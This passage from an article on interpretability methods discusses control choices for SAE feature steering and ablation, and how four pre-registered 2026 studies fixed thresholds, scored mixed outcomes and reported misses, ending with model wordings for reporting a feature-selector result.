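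The effective sample is also smaller than 72 completions, because they all come from one set of features and six prompts, and four of the seven failures came from the recipe prompt. The evidence that this set behaves unusually is good, but it does not show how often other related features would behave the same way.

Random directions can also be the wrong control. Activations vary mostly along certain directions, and a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to those. It may disrupt the model more than a feature does simply because it takes the activation somewhere unusual. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of using SAE features to suppress personal information, adds a control for this. For each selected feature f, the researchers draw 20 other active features from the same dictionary and apply

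h' = h + α · m · d_g/‖d_g‖, with m = ‖z_f d_f‖

Here d_f is the selected feature's direction, z_f is its activation at that token, and d_g is the direction of the replacement feature. The replacement is applied at the same tokens and with the same strength as the selected feature would be, so only the direction differs. If random vectors do more damage than the selected feature but random features do not, the extra damage probably comes from moving activations outside their usual range.

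Ablation needs a different form of matching, because removing ten strongly active features changes the activation more than removing ten weak ones. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds control features in random order until their combined contribution has about the same norm as that of the tested features. Selected and random features can have very different effects even at the same strength. In image models, Shi, Wei and colleagues (*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, 2026) restored an erased concept in 40% of test images on average with selected SAE features, but in only 2% with random features.

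Pythia's groups show that even exact matching on length does not equalise the effect on the output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) matches controls on how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The study steers with the difference between average activations on contrasting examples, not with SAE features. Its steering directions moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the matched controls stayed near zero, so general disruption does not explain the effect. For a claim about side effects, the researcher should instead equalise the intended effect and compare the disruption, because matching on disruption would remove the difference the researcher wants to measure.

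## How pre-registered interpretability studies have reported mixed outcomes

Duan's verdicts are hard to check because no public record shows when he wrote the rule. Several other interpretability researchers published a record of their plans in 2026, and their results were mixed too. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) looked for the layers that make a language model write a wrong plus or minus sign in mathematics, then tried to change the sign by steering. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested whether models compute intermediate values they never write down. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) measured the geometry of activation space around SAE features. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studied small models that learn a grammatical rule during training and later stop following it.

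| Study | Fixed in advance | Record | New data for the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Six predictions per model, most with a numerical pass mark; layers; steering direction | Git commits, now public | 2,253 new solutions | 23 of 29 scored predictions confirmed |
| Merin | Thresholds and labels for most analyses | Git commits in a private repository, later listed in a public one | New problems and, for some checks, new models | Passes, failures, unclear and unscorable results |
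| Richards | Hypotheses, smallest effect that matters, sample size, analysis | Public git repository | 390 passages not used in the pilot | Main prediction reversed; another untestable |
| Li and Sreedhar | Metrics, thresholds, predicted directions | Git commits, released with the paper | New training runs on original and edited text | Most of the main predictions correct; some failed or unscoreable |

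### Easy to locate, hard to steer

A single sign error can give a model the wrong answer when it computes a determinant or integrates by parts, even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct. Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 solutions from five models, some with such an error and some correct. They used 1,000 of them to choose the layers, the steering direction and the pass marks, and held out the other 2,253 for the test.

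To locate the decision, they read off at every layer how strongly the model favoured the sign it was about to write over the opposite one. In every model and on both tasks, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers for at least 70% of the errors with a clear preference. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at two late layers and counted how many wrongly written minus signs changed to plus. These are the held-out results at the highest of three strengths, beside the share of determinant errors that peaked late:

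| Model | Peaked late (determinants) | Signs changed, determinants | Signs changed, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

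Phi-4 had the most clearly located decision on determinants and was by far the hardest to steer. Even the smallest gap on determinants, between Phi-4's 4% success rate and Qwen's 24%, gives p ≈ 0.003 on Fisher's exact test, treating the solutions as independent. The result therefore does not depend on comparing a significant effect with a non-significant one, as many one-axis results do. A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, so general disruption does not explain the successes.

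For Phi-4, the researchers predicted this failure in their plan, defining it as steering changing at most 10% of the wrong signs. In the registered test, which included wrong plus signs as well as wrong minus signs, steering changed 6 of 145. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 9%, so the data support the claim that steering barely works, which is stronger than saying that the test found nothing. The researchers probably based their prediction on the discovery data, where steering had changed only 1 of 51 wrong minus signs. The held-out result therefore confirms that the failure repeats on new cases, but it is weaker evidence that they could have predicted it from a theory.

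The study offers two explanations, which it labels as exploratory. On determinants, Phi-4 preferred the wrong sign at least twice as strongly as the other models did, and steering only roughly halved that preference. The preference also came from about fifteen layers, so changing two of them left most of it in place.

Steering also introduced errors into correct solutions. In Llama, the same intervention turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs into wrong plus signs but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction removes minus signs whether or not they are errors. Steering only the faulty solutions could have made this look like a way to correct mistakes.

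### What 23 out of 29 means

The six predictions covered where the decision peaks, which layers favour the written sign, whether one direction separates minus from plus, and what three kinds of intervention do. Agarwal and colleagues scored them separately for each model:

| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
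| Phi-4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The total shouldn't be read as a success rate, because the predictions differed in difficulty and the rules differed between models. In both Mistral and Phi-4, the prediction about where the decision peaks passed on the determinants task but failed on the integration task, where Mistral reached 55.7% against a pass mark of 60% and Phi-4 reached 92.2% against 95%. The prediction was scored as a near miss for Mistral but as confirmed for Phi-4, because Phi-4's plan pooled the two tasks.

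The pass marks for steering could have led to opposite conclusions from the same result. The plan for Gemma required at least 5% of signs to change, while the plan for Phi-4 required at most 10%. A rate of 7% in both models would have confirmed that Gemma can be steered and that Phi-4 cannot. The actual rates were 27% for Gemma and 4% for Phi-4, so the overlap didn't affect the conclusions, but one pass mark for all the models would have avoided it.

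One of the 23 confirmed predictions was also exploratory, because the researchers added Llama's steering test after freezing the plan. They disclose this in the table but still count the prediction. Without it, the total is 22 of 28. The total does not include a separate plan for Llama's integration problems, where 11 of 12 pass marks were met.

The paper is inconsistent about which Gemma layers were fixed in advance. The main text lists layers 58 and 60. According to the registration appendix, the original choice was 55 and 58, the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60, and the original choice caused the four near misses. If the appendix is right, the researchers used the held-out data to choose the layers for Gemma's steering results, so those results are probably too favourable. Gemma's one confirmed prediction may have the same problem, because its 18 changed signs match the total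 from the run that steered layers 58 and 60. Readers can look for the answer in the published frozen files.

### Between pass and fail

Merin uses two thresholds so that uncertain results don't have to be called successes or failures. A value counts as "used" if replacing it changes the model's output in at least 10 percentage points more cases than a random replacement does, with an interval above zero. It counts as "not used" if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Anything else is "unclear".

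One unclear result concerns Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times. On 200 published school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 6.5% after one pass through the layers to 23% after four, a gain of 16.5 points. Merin repeated the test on variants with different names and numbers, which the model could not answer by recalling the published solutions. The plan required at least half the original gain, or 8.25 points, and the observed gain was 6.4, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 10.0. A significance test against zero would count this as a success, even though the gain fell below the pass mark. It is more accurate to call the result unclear than a success or a failure, because the interval excludes zero but includes 8.25.

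An unclear result can also limit what a researcher concludes from a clear one. In another experiment, Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step arithmetic problems and tested whether it carried the first step's result forward before answering. Merin took activations from another problem and substituted them at all five positions between the first step and the position just before the answer. When the two problems had the same final answer but different intermediate results, only 0.2–0.3% of pairs showed the output change expected if the model carried the intermediate result forward, which counts as "not held". When the final answers differed, the model gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, above zero but below the required 10%. Merin therefore concludes that the model does not carry the intermediate result forward on its own, but leaves open whether it weakly carries the final answer.

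Richards used four verdicts. A prediction is corroborated if the whole 95% interval lies above the smallest effect that matters, falsified if the whole interval lies below it, and inconclusive if the interval includes it. The verdict is undefined if the data do not allow a fair comparison.

The study measured *holonomy*, which indicates how curved a space is. Richards moved a pair of reference directions around a small loop in Gemma-2-2B's activation space and recorded how far they had rotated on return, divided by the loop's area. On a flat surface, they would not rotate. Richards predicted that loops in a plane defined by two active SAE features would have at least 25% more holonomy than loops in a plane defined by one active and one inactive feature. They had about 26% less, with an interval from 14% to 36% less.

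The first prediction received the verdict "falsified", and the paper's title calls the result a reversal. A second prediction, that holonomy would rise with the size of the activation's component in the plane, received the same verdict, although its interval ran from a 20% decrease to a 4% increase. The verdict therefore covers both a clear effect in the wrong direction and a result compatible with no effect. Richards also describes the first reduction as material, but the equivalent threshold for a decrease is 20%, which lies inside that reduction's interval. The data show that there was a reduction, but not that it was large enough to count as material.

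The two rules also conflict. In one of Merin's studies, a probe read an unwritten sum better than the best control by 0.118, with an interval from 0.094 to 0.141, when the threshold was 0.15. Merin called this unclear. Under Richards's rule, it would count as falsified, because the whole interval lies below the threshold. The effect was clearly positive but smaller than required, and both labels omit this.

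A plan can avoid these problems by comparing the interval with both zero and the smallest effect that matters. The table below applies this to the results above and to Duan's two Llama runs. The 10% threshold for Duan is again only an illustration.

| Position of the interval | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above the threshold | confirmed | Duan, narrower dictionary: collateral 12% to 39% lower; threshold 10% lower |
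| Above zero and including the threshold | positive, but perhaps too small | Merin, accuracy gain: 3.4 to 10.0 points; threshold 8.25 |
| Between zero and the threshold | positive, but too small | Merin, unwritten sum: 0.094 to 0.141; threshold 0.15 |
| Including zero and entirely below the threshold | no effect large enough to matter | Richards, magnitude: 20% lower to 4% higher; threshold 25% higher |
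| Including both zero and the threshold | inconclusive | Duan, wider dictionary: collateral 34% lower to 2% higher; threshold 10% lower |
| Entirely below zero | reversed | Richards, active features: 14% to 36% lower; threshold 25% higher |

### Checks that come before the verdict

If an experiment did not test a prediction properly, its result should not count for or against the prediction. Li and Sreedhar call such results *unscoreable*. They state in advance that a result can be scored only if the measuring instrument works and changing the training text does not damage unrelated abilities.

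The researchers' main example is a small model that learns a rule for continuing "Sue cried because" with "she". When they trained it on web text, it scored 94% on held-out sentences testing the rule by step 925 and close to zero by step 3,500, although the text still contained examples of the rule. To test whether the frequency of such examples determines whether the model keeps the rule, they used children's stories, on which it normally does, and replaced the pronoun that supports the rule with its opposite in 44%, 65% or 100% of cases.

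At 100%, the rule disappeared in all three training runs, as predicted, and at 44% it disappeared in none. At 65%, it again disappeared in all three, but two of the runs also lost unrelated grammatical abilities. Li and Sreedhar therefore did not score the 65% result, but they still report it, so readers can see that scoring it would have added another success.

A validity check also reduces the number of observations, so readers need to know how many were left. Li and Sreedhar predicted that the model's internal preference would switch from "she" to "he" at about the same time as its test score collapsed. One of the three runs failed the instrument check, so the prediction passed on only two runs, in which the switch came within 100 training steps of the collapse.

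Richards met a similar problem when comparing three kinds of plane. The random planes hardly overlapped with the feature planes on a property that the study had to match, so any comparison between them would have relied on extrapolation. Richards had anticipated this in the plan, and compared the two kinds that did overlap but left the prediction about all three undefined.

Researchers should also check that a test can detect an effect known to be present. Merin tested whether an internal value follows the operation in the question, for example by changing from a sum to a difference when the problem does. The test gave a positive result in Ouro, but when Merin later tried it on a model that was about to write such a value, it missed the value. Merin replaced it with a test that passed two new checks, and the result in Ouro was still positive. Running the check first would have ruled out the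 original test before it was used for a verdict.

One of the checks on the new test could not be scored because the model chosen for it answered only 78% of the problems correctly, and the plan required 80%. After seeing this result, Merin switched to a different model. The switch was reasonable because the statistic was already fixed, but a researcher who can keep changing models until one works has another way to get a favourable result. A plan can prevent this by naming the substitute model in advance.

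### Reporting the misses and the later analyses

Merin ends with a table giving the status and outcome of more than 60 analyses. The statuses separate pre-registered tests from pilots, exploratory work and post hoc analyses, and mark the post hoc analyses for which a rule was written down before the result was seen. The table shows that the pass mark for one study was lowered from 0.15 to 0.025 after an earlier study had missed the higher mark. The new study's margin was 0.075, so it passed only because of the change. Merin reports both facts beside the result.

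A post hoc analysis can change how readers interpret a failed prediction. After the main test, Richards checked whether the measurement had picked up stretching and shearing as well as rotation. One measure of this distortion explained about 40% of the variation in the difference between the two kinds of plane. The prediction still failed, but the reversal may partly reflect distortion instead of curvature. Richards therefore claims only that this instrument gave lower values for active-feature planes, not that meaningful directions have less curvature.

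Li and Sreedhar report failures in the main text as well as in an appendix. One prediction was that every model trained on web text would end below 50% on the pronoun test. One run ended at 77%, so they counted the prediction as failed, although that run also fell short of the 80% they required to say the rule had survived. Another prediction, about published models from other laboratories, failed by 0.008. Such a small miss is little evidence for or against the theory, but rounding it up to a pass would have given readers reason to doubt the other passes.

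### How much the records can prove

All these plans are in repositories that the researchers control, not in a third-party registry. Agarwal and colleagues say that they uploaded each plan before the corresponding held-out run. They had already collected the held-out solutions and knew which signs were wrong, but they say they had not yet measured the models' internal activations on those solutions. Richards also cites an archived copy of the repository, but the archive contains the results, so its date cannot show that the plan came first.

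Merin is unusually open about gaps in the record. The time of the first run is missing for five studies. Merin uploaded all but two of the plans before the run. One of those two set the 8.25-point threshold, so the evidence that this threshold was chosen before the run is weaker than for most of the others. However, the result missed the threshold, and a researcher who had moved it afterwards could easily have chosen one that the result passed.

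Studies with many predictions are also hard to summarise. Agarwal and colleagues scored 29 predictions, but readers cannot calculate how many would pass by chance, because most of the pass criteria are not significance tests and several predictions concern the same intervention. Li and Sreedhar report that, for one of their predictions, four doses in random order would match the predicted order one time in 24, or about 4%. They add that the evidence therefore rests mainly on having registered the direction and thresholds beforehand.

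Most of the thresholds are also judgement calls. Nobody has shown that 25% more holonomy matters, or that half the original accuracy gain is the right amount to require. Outside scrutiny has been limited. Li and Sreedhar presented their paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, and the other three studies are preprints. In all four, the researchers scored their own predictions.

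### Specimen wordings

The two passages below apply these practices to Duan's main selector in Llama. They use the approximate intervals and power calculated earlier. The first passage reports the weak result from the wider dictionary:

In the 128,000-feature dictionary, the verdict was weak. The predicted-clean features did better than the predicted-messy ones on both axes, but neither difference was significant. The difference in stability was 0.038 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.081, p = 0.081), and the difference in collateral per effect was −0.046 (95% interval −0.099 to 0.007, p = 0.088). The selector may have no benefit, or it may reduce collateral by as much as a third. With 25 features per group, the study had about a 41% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation on either axis. The comparison of signed stability gave p = 0.034, but it is exploratory because signed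 stability was not part of the verdict rule.

In an abstract, this could become: "In the wider dictionary, the study was too small to show whether the selector works."

The second passage reports the one-axis result from the narrower dictionary:

The results for the 32,000-feature dictionary partly supported the prediction. The predicted-clean features had 26% lower collateral per effect than the predicted-messy ones (95% interval: 12% to 39% lower; p = 0.00013, or 0.0008 after Holm correction for the eight main tests). Their stability was 0.009 higher (95% interval: 0.007 lower to 0.025 higher; p = 0.28), so it is uncertain whether there is an effect on stability. The difference between the effects on the two axes was not significant (p = 0.053, assuming independent axes). These results compare the features ranked best with those ranked worst, so they do not show that the selector beats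 random choice.

The abstract could say: "The selector separated features with low and high collateral, but its effect on stability is uncertain."
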